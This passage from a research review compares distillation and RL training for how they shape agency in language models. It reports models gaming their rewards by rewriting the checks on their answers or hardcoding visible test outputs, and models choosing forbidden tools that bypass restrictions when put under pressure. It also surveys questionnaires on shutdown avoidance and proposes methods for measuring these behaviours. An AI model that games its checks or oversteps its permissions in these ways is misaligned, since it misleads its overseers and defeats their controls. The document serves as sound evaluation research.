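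Two further results support the view that GD measures something other than skill. First, the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and a similar order appeared in the test of whether they rebuilt a fallen tower, except among the Gemini models. Second, Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, although neither prompt included anything about measuring blocks. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of its attainable return.

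A model might also do worse on a larger task because long conversations can impair its performance. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so conversation length was not the main cause. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception, doing worse in some of the longer conversations.

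### Other explanations for a low or high score

GD measures motivation only if the model can combine the parts of a task. Everitt and colleagues read the models' logs and found that they nearly always had the right general approach, although in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

The results from Alazraki and colleagues show how much this assumption matters. Their questions require one everyday judgment and one arithmetic operation, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the 29-point drop. They attribute it to unfamiliarity. In a statistical test, the combined questions appeared less similar to the models' training data than the separate steps did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons most involved in the combined questions overlapped 39% with those for the arithmetic step but only 3% with those for the everyday judgment. A researcher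 who applied the GD formula to these questions would mistake much of this difficulty for low motivation.

The number of measurements in the block tasks is better evidence of low effort, because taking another reading requires no new skill. But unfamiliarity could distort a comparison of training methods if one group of models had trained on more multi-step problems than the other. The AgentCoMa results show no clear difference of this kind. The distilled 32-billion-parameter R1 model dropped from 90.0% on the separate steps to 60.0% on the combined questions, and SimpleRL, an RL-trained model of the same size, dropped from 93.9% to 66.7%. Averaged over five models of each kind, the drop was 28 points for reasoning models with supervised training and 32 points for those with RL. The models come from several families, so the 4-point difference is weak evidence that the training method matters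 here.

The method also assumes that models need less motivation for short subtasks than for long tasks. If a model makes little effort on the subtasks too, the simulation will underestimate its skill and overestimate its GD. Suppose model A could attain 18 but was careless in the separate tests, so the simulation predicted only 16. Its measured GD would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If the prediction fell to 15, the model would appear fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues point out that most models scored below 1, which would be hard to explain if the subtasks required just as much motivation. That supports the assumption in general, but it doesn't show that distilled and RL-trained models would be equally careful on short tasks.

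Small differences in return can also change the ratio a lot. With three blocks of random height, the best two-block tower is on average only 1.25 cm taller than a random one. An error of 0.25 cm in a model's average return would change its GD by 0.2 if its attainable return were close to the maximum. With five blocks, the average gap is 2.5 cm, and the same error would change GD by 0.1. Everitt and colleagues also left out runs that a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This was rare among the larger models, but in a study of persistence it could exclude the runs in which a model gave up or kept repeating the same steps.

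Thomas Kwa raises two other objections in *GDM paper*, a forum discussion of the study. He thinks the benchmark is mostly saturated because Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score over 95% and even GPT-4 scores over 70%. Everitt and colleagues instead emphasise that most models fall short of full goal-directedness. Both can be true, but saturation is a serious problem for comparing training methods, because if both arms scored close to 1, we couldn't tell which was more goal-directed. Comparing today's models would probably require much harder tasks.

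Kwa also objects that the method works only when a task splits cleanly into subtasks whose results predict performance on the whole task. Stacking blocks meets this condition, but nobody has a formula that predicts how well a model will repair a large program from its scores on reading, editing and testing code. Everitt and colleagues accept this limit. They hope that a model's goal-directedness on tasks that do split up will indicate its goal-directedness on others, and the consistent ranking across their four tasks gives some support for this. But all four tasks involve blocks, and the researchers suggest that a proper test would cover hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

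### A later study of a reasoning model

Everitt and colleagues did not test reasoning models systematically. In the closest later study, Arghal and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. They cite the earlier work and its concern about skill, but they did not use the GD formula. They asked the model to find its way across a grid with walls and compared each move with the moves on a shortest path.

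The share of good moves fell as the grids became larger and had more walls. This could reflect weaker planning as easily as weaker pursuit of the goal, because comparing moves with the shortest path doesn't account for how well this model could navigate. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not simply responding to a particular layout.

In another of their tests, the model needed a key to open a door, and it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves that were not on a shortest path went towards the key. Since the model could reach the goal even when it needed the key, these detours look more like distraction than inability. A researcher could run the same test on a distilled and an RL-trained model, provided both always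 succeeded when they needed the key. Nobody seems to have done this, or to have calculated GD for two such models from the same base.

### Closing the loophole

For tasks that don't split into parts, a researcher can measure skill by running the same tasks with the loophole closed. The researcher pairs checkpoints that succeed equally often in the closed version and compares their exploit rates in the open one. A model has to solve the tasks to succeed in the closed version, so it can't qualify for a match by copying the answers. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that every report on reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists when the loophole is closed, how many independent runs the researchers made, and how they decided what counted as an exploit.

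Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used separate conditions of this kind. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, by RL on programming problems, and let the models rewrite the function that tested their programs. After training, they measured how often the models cheated when they could rewrite this function, and measured programming skill when they could not. The skill scores therefore could not include success from rewriting the tests.

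Closing a loophole doesn't necessarily make the honest task harder. When Thaman did so, average task success barely changed. But a researcher should check this for each model, since tighter file permissions could also block an honest method that one model tends to use. A model might also waste steps trying to use the closed loophole, which would make it look less skilled than it is and lead the researcher to pair it with a weaker model. Removing all trace of the loophole avoids this problem better than leaving it visible but locked.

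One could skip the closed version and use the success rate among runs in which the model didn't cheat. Roth and colleagues report this figure for 12 models. Five of them won between 55% and 58% of the games in which they didn't cheat, but their cheating rates ranged from 9.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 25.9% for GLM-5.1. This looks like a large difference in propensity to cheat among equally skilled models.

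Models tend to cheat in the harder games, so the honest sample contains mostly the easier ones. Suppose a model plays 50 easy games and 50 hard ones, and playing honestly would win 90% of the easy games and 20% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. If it cheats in 30 of the hard games and none of the easy ones, it would win 49 of the remaining 70 games, or 70%. An equally skilled model that never cheats would score 55%, so matching on this figure would pair the cheating model with a more skilled honest one. Running every game with the loophole closed removes the bias.

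The matched tasks should also resemble those in the agency test as closely as possible. In settings with a hidden answer file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 73% of honest games and cheated in 1.8% of series of games, while Gemini 3.1 Pro won 72% and cheated in 7.2%. In settings with a faulty game program, Claude won 67% of honest games and cheated in 36% of series, while Gemini won 62% and cheated in 8%. Each model played only five series of each game, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, testing only one kind of loophole could give a misleading answer about which of two matched models is more inclined to exploit loopholes.

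Wu and Tang's training runs also show why researchers should record failed exploits. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but with checks that their own programs could not pass. They then attempted legitimate solutions for about 15 steps, with little success, before replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions. Counting only successful exploits would have given a low exploit rate at the start, even though the models were already rewriting the tests.

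The difficulty of the training problems also affected whether models returned to cheating. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while the weaker Llama model still returned to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could influence each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. Two RL-trained models could therefore succeed equally often in the closed version but differ in exploit rate, because one of them rarely earned rewards honestly early in training.

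Closing the loophole does not solve over-adjustment. A persistent model still completes more tasks honestly, so matching on honest success tends to pair it with a less persistent but more skilled model. The method is better suited to comparing exploit rates than persistence. If the tasks also split into parts, the researcher could calculate GD in the closed version and use both methods together.

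### Offering a permitted tool and a forbidden one

Another approach is to test models on choices that require almost no skill. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools for each task, one permitted and one forbidden. In a cybersecurity task, for example, the forbidden tool might bypass the system's restrictions to access a log. The researchers told the models that both tools achieve the same result and warned them of the harm the forbidden one would cause. The tools are simulated, so a model doesn't need to know how to carry out an attack. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also limit the role of skill, by asking very easy questions.

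The two tools have equivalent descriptions, but the forbidden tool always works, while every valid call to the permitted tool returns an error message attributing the failure to the system rather than the call. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. Meanwhile it receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines, costs or its own replacement. The PropensityScore is the percentage of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point. Across 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure, the average for 12 models was 46.9%. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score, 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 79.0%.

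Sehwag and colleagues compared these scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The correlation was only about 0.10, and they conclude that propensity is largely separate from capability. The direction of the correlation is unclear, because the caption of their graph relates capability to the PropensityScore, while the main text relates it to safety, which is 100 minus that score. Either way, 12 models are too few to establish that there is no relationship, since the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.5 to +0.6. Chat ratings are also a poor measure of the skills needed to use tools.

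Skill may still affect the choice of tool. The forbidden tool needs no input, but a model often has to gather several pieces of information before it can call the permitted one. A weak model might choose the forbidden tool because it is easier to use. A fairer version would require the same input for both tools.

The score is also hard to interpret as a measure of agency. An agentic model might be more likely to switch tools after an error, because switching works around an obstacle. But a model can also score low because it obeys the rules, keeps retrying the permitted tool or gives up. GPT-4o abandoned the task at 52% of pressure levels, compared with 12% for o3, and its score of 46.1% might have been higher if it had given up less often. The score also depends on whether a model recognises danger. When the forbidden tools had harmless-sounding names, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to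 59.3%, although the warnings about the consequences were the same.

In Thaman's tests, o3 exploited loopholes far more often than GPT-4o, but in PropensityBench it used forbidden tools less than a quarter as often. This may be because PropensityBench's explicit warnings restrain o3 more than GPT-4o, whereas Thaman's tasks left the models to find loopholes themselves. To compare distillation with RL using the two-tool design, a researcher would need to include versions without a warning, let the permitted tool succeed in some runs, and record retries, switches and abandoned tasks separately.

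## Comparing checkpoints along both training curves

A matched pair compares distillation and RL at only one skill level, but the gap in agency could be larger or smaller at others. To check, researchers can save checkpoints throughout training and compare the two arms at every skill level both reach.

### The procedure

1. Start both arms from the same base model and use the same training prompts.
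2. Save checkpoints at short, regular intervals, with the base model as the first one.
3. Measure the skill of every checkpoint on tasks without a loophole.
4. Measure the agency of every checkpoint, for example by its exploit rate, with the same tasks, tools and token limit throughout.
5. Plot agency against skill for each arm. Training steps and compute don't appear on this graph.
6. Find the range of skill that both arms cover. Within that range, estimate each arm's agency at a given skill by drawing a straight line between the two nearest checkpoints.
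7. Subtract the distilled arm's agency from the RL arm's at each level of skill, and report the gap as a curve.
8. Train each arm several times with different random seeds, and use the spread between runs to put an interval around the gap.

For step 6, suppose two neighbouring checkpoints have skills s₁ and s₂ and agency scores a₁ and a₂. The arm's estimated agency at a skill s between them is

$$a(s) = a_1 + \frac{s - s_1}{s_2 - s_1}\,(a_2 - a_1)$$

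and the gap in step 7 is

$$\Delta(s) = a_{\text{RL}}(s) - a_{\text{distill}}(s)$$

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the distilled arm has checkpoints with accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60%, which exploit loopholes in 4%, 6% and 9% of tasks. The RL arm has checkpoints with accuracies of 35%, 45% and 55%, which exploit loopholes in 5%, 9% and 14% of tasks. No two checkpoints have the same accuracy, but the arms' accuracy ranges overlap between 40% and 55%. The table shows interpolated values in italics.

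| Accuracy | Exploit rate, distilled | Exploit rate, RL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | none | 5% | unknown |
| 40% | 4% | *7%* | 3 points |
| 45% | *5%* | 9% | 4 points |
| 50% | 6% | *11.5%* | 5.5 points |
| 55% | *7.5%* | 14% | 6.5 points |
| 60% | 9% | none | unknown |

The gap averages 4.75 points over the shared range, but the curve is more informative because the gap more than doubles as accuracy rises. Comparing only the final checkpoints would give a gap of 5 points (14% against 9%), which is smaller than the 6.5-point gap at 55% accuracy because the distilled arm's exploit rate rose further as its accuracy increased to 60%.

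The gap at 60% accuracy is unknown because the RL arm never reached that accuracy. Extending the RL arm's last line segment would give an exploit rate of 16.5% and a gap of 7.5 points. If the exploit rate levelled off at 14% instead, the gap would be 5 points, and the data are consistent with both.

Drawing a straight line between checkpoints is only reliable when they are closely spaced. In *Countdown-Code*, models that had first imitated a small amount of cheating began RL with a cheating rate near zero and learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps. In two of them, the cheating rate peaked at 80% to 90%. If a researcher saved a checkpoint only every 100 steps, a straight line could make a sudden jump look like a steady rise. A short trial run would show where the behaviour changes quickly, so that the researcher could save more checkpoints there.

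### Uncertainty in the gap

Ten checkpoints from one run are not ten independent observations, because each one develops from the one before. The interval around the gap should therefore come from separate runs. Suppose a researcher trains each arm five times. At 50% accuracy, the estimated exploit rates have a standard deviation of 2 points across the RL runs and 1 point across the distilled runs. The standard error of the gap is then

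$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{5} + \frac{1^2}{5}} = 1 \text{ point}$$

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard errors in each direction, so the interval for the 5.5-point gap is about 3 to 8 points.

This interval covers differences between training runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of test tasks, which all the runs share. *Agentic-OPD* (Bian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for that uncertainty by resampling the tasks and comparing checkpoints on the same resampled set each time. It also combines results from three random seeds. Errors in the skill scores matter too, because they shift points horizontally on the graph, and these errors are large when the benchmark is small.

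### The closest experiment measured forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues ran a comparison much like this one, but measured forgetting instead of agency. Training a model on a new task often damages abilities it already had, and they wanted to know whether RL does less damage than supervised training when both reach the same accuracy on the new task.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. In mathematics, the supervised arm was distillation in the sense used here. R1 wrote up to 16 answers to each problem, and the researchers kept one correct answer per problem, which was possible for 96% of the problems. GPT-4o supplied the chemistry answers. The RL arm used the same prompts and rewarded only success, with no KL-divergence penalty. They measured forgetting as the fall in the model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks, in areas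 such as common sense, general knowledge and programming.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its score on the old ones, then fitted a curve to the models within 2 points of the frontier. The frontier is the set of models that no other model beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. The settings they list allow 80 combinations for supervised training but only 10 for RL. Extra attempts can only improve a frontier, so this imbalance should have favoured supervised training.

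RL still preserved old abilities better. As its accuracy on the new task rose, its scores on the old tasks hardly changed, whereas supervised training always lost some of the old abilities. The loss was greatest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop on the old ones. In chemistry and tool use, the supervised models kept some of their old abilities at lower accuracies, then lost them quickly as accuracy rose. Comparing a single pair of checkpoints matched at low accuracy would have missed most of RL's advantage there. The researchers saw the same advantage in a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a can and then to open and close drawers.

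They also measured how much training had changed the internal representations of supervised and RL-trained models with similar accuracy on the new task. They compared how each model represented random Wikipedia paragraphs with how the base model did, on a scale where 1 means that the relationships between paragraphs are unchanged. The RL-trained models scored 0.94 and the supervised ones 0.56, so supervised training had changed the representations much more, despite the similar accuracy.

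A researcher could study agency with much of this design, but not with its frontier. The frontier suits forgetting because less forgetting is always better, but neither more nor less agency is always better. A frontier of the lowest exploit rates would show only the least exploitation each method can produce at a given skill level. To find how much each method usually produces, the researcher should average all the runs.

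### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for something that would predict forgetting whichever method had caused it. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the base model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over inputs from the new task:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The main test of this was a small task that could be repeated hundreds of times. A simple neural network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned earlier to recognise clothing, and forgetting was measured as the accuracy it lost on clothing.

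Two networks can be equally accurate at this task but be at very different distances from the base. Suppose that, given a 4, the base assigns a probability of 18% to each even label and 2% to each odd label. After training, two networks both assign a total of 99% to the even labels and divide the remaining 1% equally among the odd ones. The first divides the 99% equally among the five even labels, and its KL divergence is about 0.14. The second assigns 95% to the label 0 and 1% to each of the other even labels, and its KL divergence is about 2.01.

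Supervised training can produce a network like the second one because someone has to choose the labels. In one version, the researchers labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. RL rewarded any label of the right parity, so the network could earn reward without changing the labels it already used.

A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task (R² = 0.96) and 71% in the language models. Measures of changes in the weights or internal activity accounted for only 34% to 58% in the digit task. The researchers also calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its base. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which is good evidence that distance from the base mattered more than the training algorithm, at least in this task.

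### The distillation control

In the experiment most relevant to comparing distillation with RL, a control on the same digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a student by supervised learning on labels from an RL-trained network. The student matched its teacher, within noise, on both the new task and the old one. RL's advantage therefore came from the outputs the network had learned to produce, and imitating those outputs was enough to reproduce it.

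An agency experiment should include the same control as a third arm, a student distilled from the RL arm's own model, because two arms alone can't show whether distillation passes on the tendency to exploit. Suppose RL checkpoints exploit 11.5% of tasks at 50% accuracy and students of an outside teacher exploit 6%. If students of the RL model also exploit about 11.5%, the 5.5-point gap depends on which model's text the student imitates, and distillation can pass on the behaviour. If they exploit only 6%, imitation has passed on the skill without the tendency to exploit.

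Shenfeld and colleagues ran this control only on the small network. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar one on language models in *Retaining by Doing*. They took text that a model had generated during an RL run and used it to train another copy of the model by supervised learning. This copy gained slightly less on the new task than the RL-trained model and forgot only slightly more, so it kept most of RL's resistance to forgetting.

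### Agreement on forgetting, disagreement on its cause

In their main experiment, Chen, Razin and colleagues compared RL with supervised training on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained smaller Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve Countdown, a number puzzle. The table shows how many points each model gained on its new task and how many it lost, on average, on the others. A negative loss is an improvement.

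| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | RL: gain | RL: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

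Only the Qwen models trained on general knowledge are close to a matched pair. Their gains differ by 1 point and their losses by more than 14. In three other rows RL gained more and still lost less, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain its smaller losses. The two instruction-following rows are harder to interpret, because supervised training gained about 7 points more and some of its losses could result from learning more.

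Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied the same question inside a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They identified 297 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the base model relied on, and counted how many stayed in use after training. They grouped the trained models by whether they scored below 50%, from 50% to 65%, or above 65% on the new task. Supervised training and RL kept similar shares of the original heads at low scores, but in the highest group RL kept 15.8 percentage points more.

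That comparison is less well controlled than the one by Shenfeld and colleagues. The RL arm continued from the supervised model instead of starting from the base, so it shows what RL adds to supervised training. The score groups are also wide, and RL made smaller gains on the new task, so its models may have had lower scores than the supervised ones in the same group. That would exaggerate RL's advantage.

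RL preserved more of the original model in all three studies, but the evidence is mixed on whether KL divergence explains this. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. RL always had the lowest values of both, but among the supervised models a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. Pooling different tasks may partly explain the weak correlation, because the supervised models had divergences of roughly 800 to 1,250 on Countdown and below 50 on general knowledge. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that the RL-trained model forgot less despite having the larger divergence. However, they measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

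KL divergence from the base model is worth recording for every checkpoint, because two checkpoints with equal skill may have moved very different distances from their common base. None of the evidence above shows that KL divergence predicts agency.

### Curves that do not overlap

Both arms start from the same base model, where the gap between them is zero by definition, so a useful comparison needs both arms to improve and their scores to overlap. In DeepSeek's experiment with a shared base, the RL arm finished more than 25 points below the distilled arm on AIME 2024, so even a full set of checkpoints would have included no RL models to compare with distilled ones in that range.

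Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Right in the Right Way*. They plotted true accuracy against cheating for several training methods on a version of Countdown in which the model could rewrite the file that tested its answers. They first distilled a 3-billion-parameter model on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which involved cheating. The distilled model rarely cheated, but its accuracy barely improved. When they continued its training with RL, it cheated more than 96% of the time, regardless of the strength of the KL-divergence penalty.

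Interpolation can't help here because the two methods produced models at opposite ends of the graph. The RL-trained model had also stopped doing the arithmetic and was rewriting the tests instead, so its true accuracy is a poor guide to what it could do with the loophole closed. A distilled model with the same true accuracy might be unable to solve problems that the RL-trained model could solve.

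A researcher can sometimes widen the overlap by training the weaker arm for longer or trying other learning rates. But when Chen, Razin and colleagues lowered the learning rate in supervised training on a model's own answers, the model couldn't reach the same accuracy on the new task even after more passes through the data, although it forgot less. If the arms still don't overlap, the researcher should report the missing range rather than extrapolate.

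The procedure also needs more than one base model. In *Countdown-Code*, only two of the eight models trained with RL alone learned to cheat. An experiment on one of the other six might find no gap at any skill level, even though RL has a large effect on some models.

### Early checkpoints against late ones

When one arm learns faster, matching on skill pairs an early checkpoint from that arm with a late one from the other. An early checkpoint may still be changing in ways that have little to do with skill. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen et al., 2026) tracked a range of behaviours during supervised training and RL. Under supervised training, some behaviours, including sycophancy, worsened early and then partly recovered, while others kept getting worse. One model's instruction-following score was 7.4 points below its starting level at the first checkpoint tested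 and 11.8 points below at the last.

To check whether timing matters, a researcher can compare runs that reach the same accuracy at different stages of training. One distilled run could pass 50% accuracy early in a long training run, while another, trained on less data, ends at 50%. If both have an exploit rate of about 6% at that accuracy, the stage of training probably doesn't explain the gap with RL. If the rates are 6% and 10%, the stage of training explains a good part of the gap. The same test is possible in the RL arm, although what it means to stop RL early is a separate question.

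Learning-rate schedules cause a related problem. Supervised training often makes large changes to the weights at first and smaller ones towards the end. A checkpoint saved halfway through may therefore score worse than it would if the learning rate had been lowered first. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can train other models, reports a training run carried out by Claude Opus 5.5 in which the final reduction in the learning rate raised the score by 6.8 points.

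Suppose a correction of that size applies to the first two distilled checkpoints in the worked example, so that they would score 46.8% and 56.8% after a proper final stage of training, instead of 40% and 50%. If their exploit rates stayed the same, the distilled arm's estimated rate at 50% accuracy would fall from 6% to about 4.6%, and the gap would grow from 5.5 points to 6.9. But the exploit rates might also change during the final stage, so adjusting accuracy alone isn't a reliable correction.

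The problem may affect only one arm. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues used a constant learning rate for RL, but either a constant or a falling one for supervised training. The simplest remedy is to use a constant rate in both arms. Another, which takes more compute, is to copy each checkpoint, train the copy briefly with a falling rate, and then test it.

Skill can also fall during training, or stay level while behaviour changes, so that one level of accuracy corresponds to two or more exploit rates. For example, an RL run might reach 50% accuracy with an exploit rate of 8%, rise to 55%, and return to 50% with an exploit rate of 20%. The average of the two rates would describe neither checkpoint. The researcher should decide in advance to compare the first checkpoint at which each run reaches a given accuracy, and plot the later part of the curve separately.

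### Equal scores on different problems

Checkpoints with similar scores may solve different problems, even when they come from the same run. Bian and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model by RL to answer questions with a search tool and tested 100 checkpoints on the same questions. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 questions, but 4,553 questions (62% more) were each solved by at least three checkpoints. They found similar gaps in four other kinds of agentic task, including shopping online and following household instructions in a text-based world.

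Some of the 4,553 questions may be ones that the model occasionally got right throughout training, rather than ones it learned to solve reliably and then forgot. If each of 100 checkpoints had an independent 5% chance of solving a question, there would be about an 88% chance that at least three of them solved it.

A second experiment, with a 4-billion-parameter model, also shows that checkpoints with similar total scores can solve different questions. Bian and colleagues used 2,000 questions to compare earlier checkpoints with a model they were trying to improve. A checkpoint from step 490 scored 54.9% and solved 57 of the questions that this model failed. A checkpoint from step 250 scored 52.75%, which would count as matched with a margin of 3 points, but it solved 78 of the questions that the model failed.

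Such differences can distort the agency test. Suppose a distilled and an RL checkpoint both score 50%, but the distilled one is better at finding information and the RL one is better at writing programs. If most of the test tasks involve programming, the distilled model will get stuck more often and so have more reason to use a loophole. A researcher can check for this by counting how many problems both models solve and comparing that overlap with the overlap between two runs of the same arm. They can also repeat the agency comparison on tasks that both models usually solve when the loophole is closed.

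Two checkpoints with the same score may also respond quite differently to further training. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), earlier work found that checkpoints with higher accuracy after supervised training sometimes produced weaker models after identical RL.

### No direct study of agency yet

No published study appears to have plotted agency against skill for checkpoints from distillation and RL runs that started from the same base model. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models, but both studies used finished models, so their results cover only the end points of the training curves.

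The study by Elcock and colleagues comes nearest to this comparison. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, using both supervised training and RL, and tested intermediate checkpoints. Their 15 measures included questionnaires about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and accepting correction. Across all the measures, the average absolute change in score was 4.96 points after supervised training and 1.53 after RL. With a margin of 5 points, 47 of the 60 combinations of model and measure were equivalent to the starting model after RL, compared with 32 after supervised training.

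This seems to count against the idea that RL makes models more agentic, but the evidence is indirect. The questionnaires measure a model's stated preferences among outcomes, not its behaviour when a task becomes difficult. The averages also don't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse, and the changes under supervised training were about evenly split between the two. Elcock and colleagues plotted behaviour against training progress instead of skill, but they found that much of the change under supervised training had already happened by the time the models had learned the task. Stopping earlier, at a matched level of skill, might therefore not remove it.

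In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied specification gaming more directly by training 11 models with RL in three environments. They found that learning from a model's own responses preserved some protection against harmful behaviour, which training on responses from elsewhere bypassed. Larger models were safer in some environments but exploited the reward more harmfully in others. Both results suggest that the outcome of comparing distillation with RL could depend on the teacher and the tasks. *Countdown-Code* and the work by Damani and colleagues measure cheating during training, but their RL arms in these experiments continued from distilled models, so they can't show how two separate arms would compare.

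*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines how models reach correct answers by illegitimate shortcuts. It conjectures that RL encourages these shortcuts because it rewards a correct guess as much as a proper derivation, and it describes a controlled training experiment as the natural next step. The training method that Shenfeld and colleagues used already provides much of what such an experiment needs. A team could train models the same way, keep the checkpoints, and test how often each one exploits loopholes and how long it persists after a setback.

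## What stays unequal after matching, and what the remaining difference means

Two equally skilled models can still differ in what they know, what habits they picked up from a teacher and how they reason. So even if that experiment found that the RL arm exploited more loopholes at every level of skill, it would not establish that rewarding a model for outcomes makes it more agentic. Matching on skill can also distort the estimated effect of the training method, and even reverse its sign, because training itself changes skill.

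### Knowledge from the teacher

An outside teacher can give a student facts and techniques that the base model lacks. Kim and colleagues tried to separate this new knowledge from the teacher's way of reasoning. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with two distilled versions of it. DeepSeek trained the first on 800,000 samples from R1. Kim and colleagues trained the second on QwQ-32B's solutions to questions that the base model had already answered correctly at least once in 256 attempts. The second model could therefore learn a better way to reach answers it could already find, but in principle no new knowledge.

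Both students became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's solved more problems when given many attempts. On AIME 2025, it solved 70.0% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model, which did no better with 512. The reasoning-only student beat the base model with few attempts but lost its lead with more, much as RL-trained models do. It also became worse at some hard questions. Of the 34 MATH-500 questions that the base model answered correctly in 5 to 16 of 256 attempts, ten fell into a lower band of success after the reasoning-only distillation, and none did after DeepSeek's.

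Kim and colleagues base their view that only new knowledge extends what a distilled model can solve on this contrast. However, the reasoning-only student also trained on at most 30,000 solutions, less than a twentieth as many as DeepSeek's student. A solution to a question the base model could already answer might also contain a theorem that model had never used. The experiments covered only mathematics and models of up to 3 billion parameters.

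The teacher's knowledge matters in a test of agency because a model needs knowledge to find loopholes. A student that learns from its teacher's traces how a testing script works may find loopholes that an RL-trained model with the same mathematics score would miss. The student's exploit rate would then be higher because it had more opportunities, even if its propensity to exploit them were the same.

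### Habits copied along with the answers

A teacher's traces can also contain the exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, the model receives a number puzzle in one file and the code that checks its answer in another, and it can edit both. The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, occasionally rewrote the check when it couldn't find a solution. *Countdown-Code* kept every trace that passed the check, a common way to filter training data, so the successful cheats stayed in and made up 1.2% of the final set, or about 190 traces.

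The effect of these traces varied greatly between models. None of the models in the table had learned to cheat under RL alone.

| Model | Cheating under RL after distillation |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Peaked at 80–90% |
| Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 80–90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Below 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Below 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Near zero |

The researchers then varied the share of cheating traces in a fixed set of 2,000. With 10% or 20%, two small Qwen models ended up cheating in roughly half of their attempts. With 5%, one reached about 40% and the other only 19%. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% with all three shares, though it took longer with 5%. The 10% set contained about 200 cheating traces. The original set of 15,600 traces contained nearly the same number, but the same Llama model stayed below 20% after training on it. The share of cheating traces therefore seems to matter more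 than their number. However, the smaller set also contained far fewer honest solutions, so the model may have been worse at the puzzle and had more need to cheat.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also have learned a particular way to cheat from the traces. After distillation and RL, it almost always cheated by rewriting the check, as its teacher had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat under RL alone, always changed the puzzle's target number instead. These are different models, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The 7-billion-parameter model also cheated when it had no check to rewrite. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, it often wrote programs that just returned the answers to the visible tests. The share of its passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards.

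The students hardly cheated before RL began, so an agency test given straight after distillation would have found almost no difference between a student that was ready to learn cheating and one that was not. Removing the cheating traces before distillation kept cheating near zero throughout RL. An experimenter could therefore train one distilled arm on all the traces and another on only the honest ones, and report the exploit rate of the traces. The same precaution applies to an RL arm that begins with some distillation, as R1's training did.

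### Styles of reasoning

Similarly accurate models can also reason in different ways. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn reasoning traces into diagrams showing the partial solutions a model tried and whether each move was a calculation, a check of earlier work or a return to try something else. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini reached similar accuracy, but R1 tried more alternatives and a smaller share of them succeeded.

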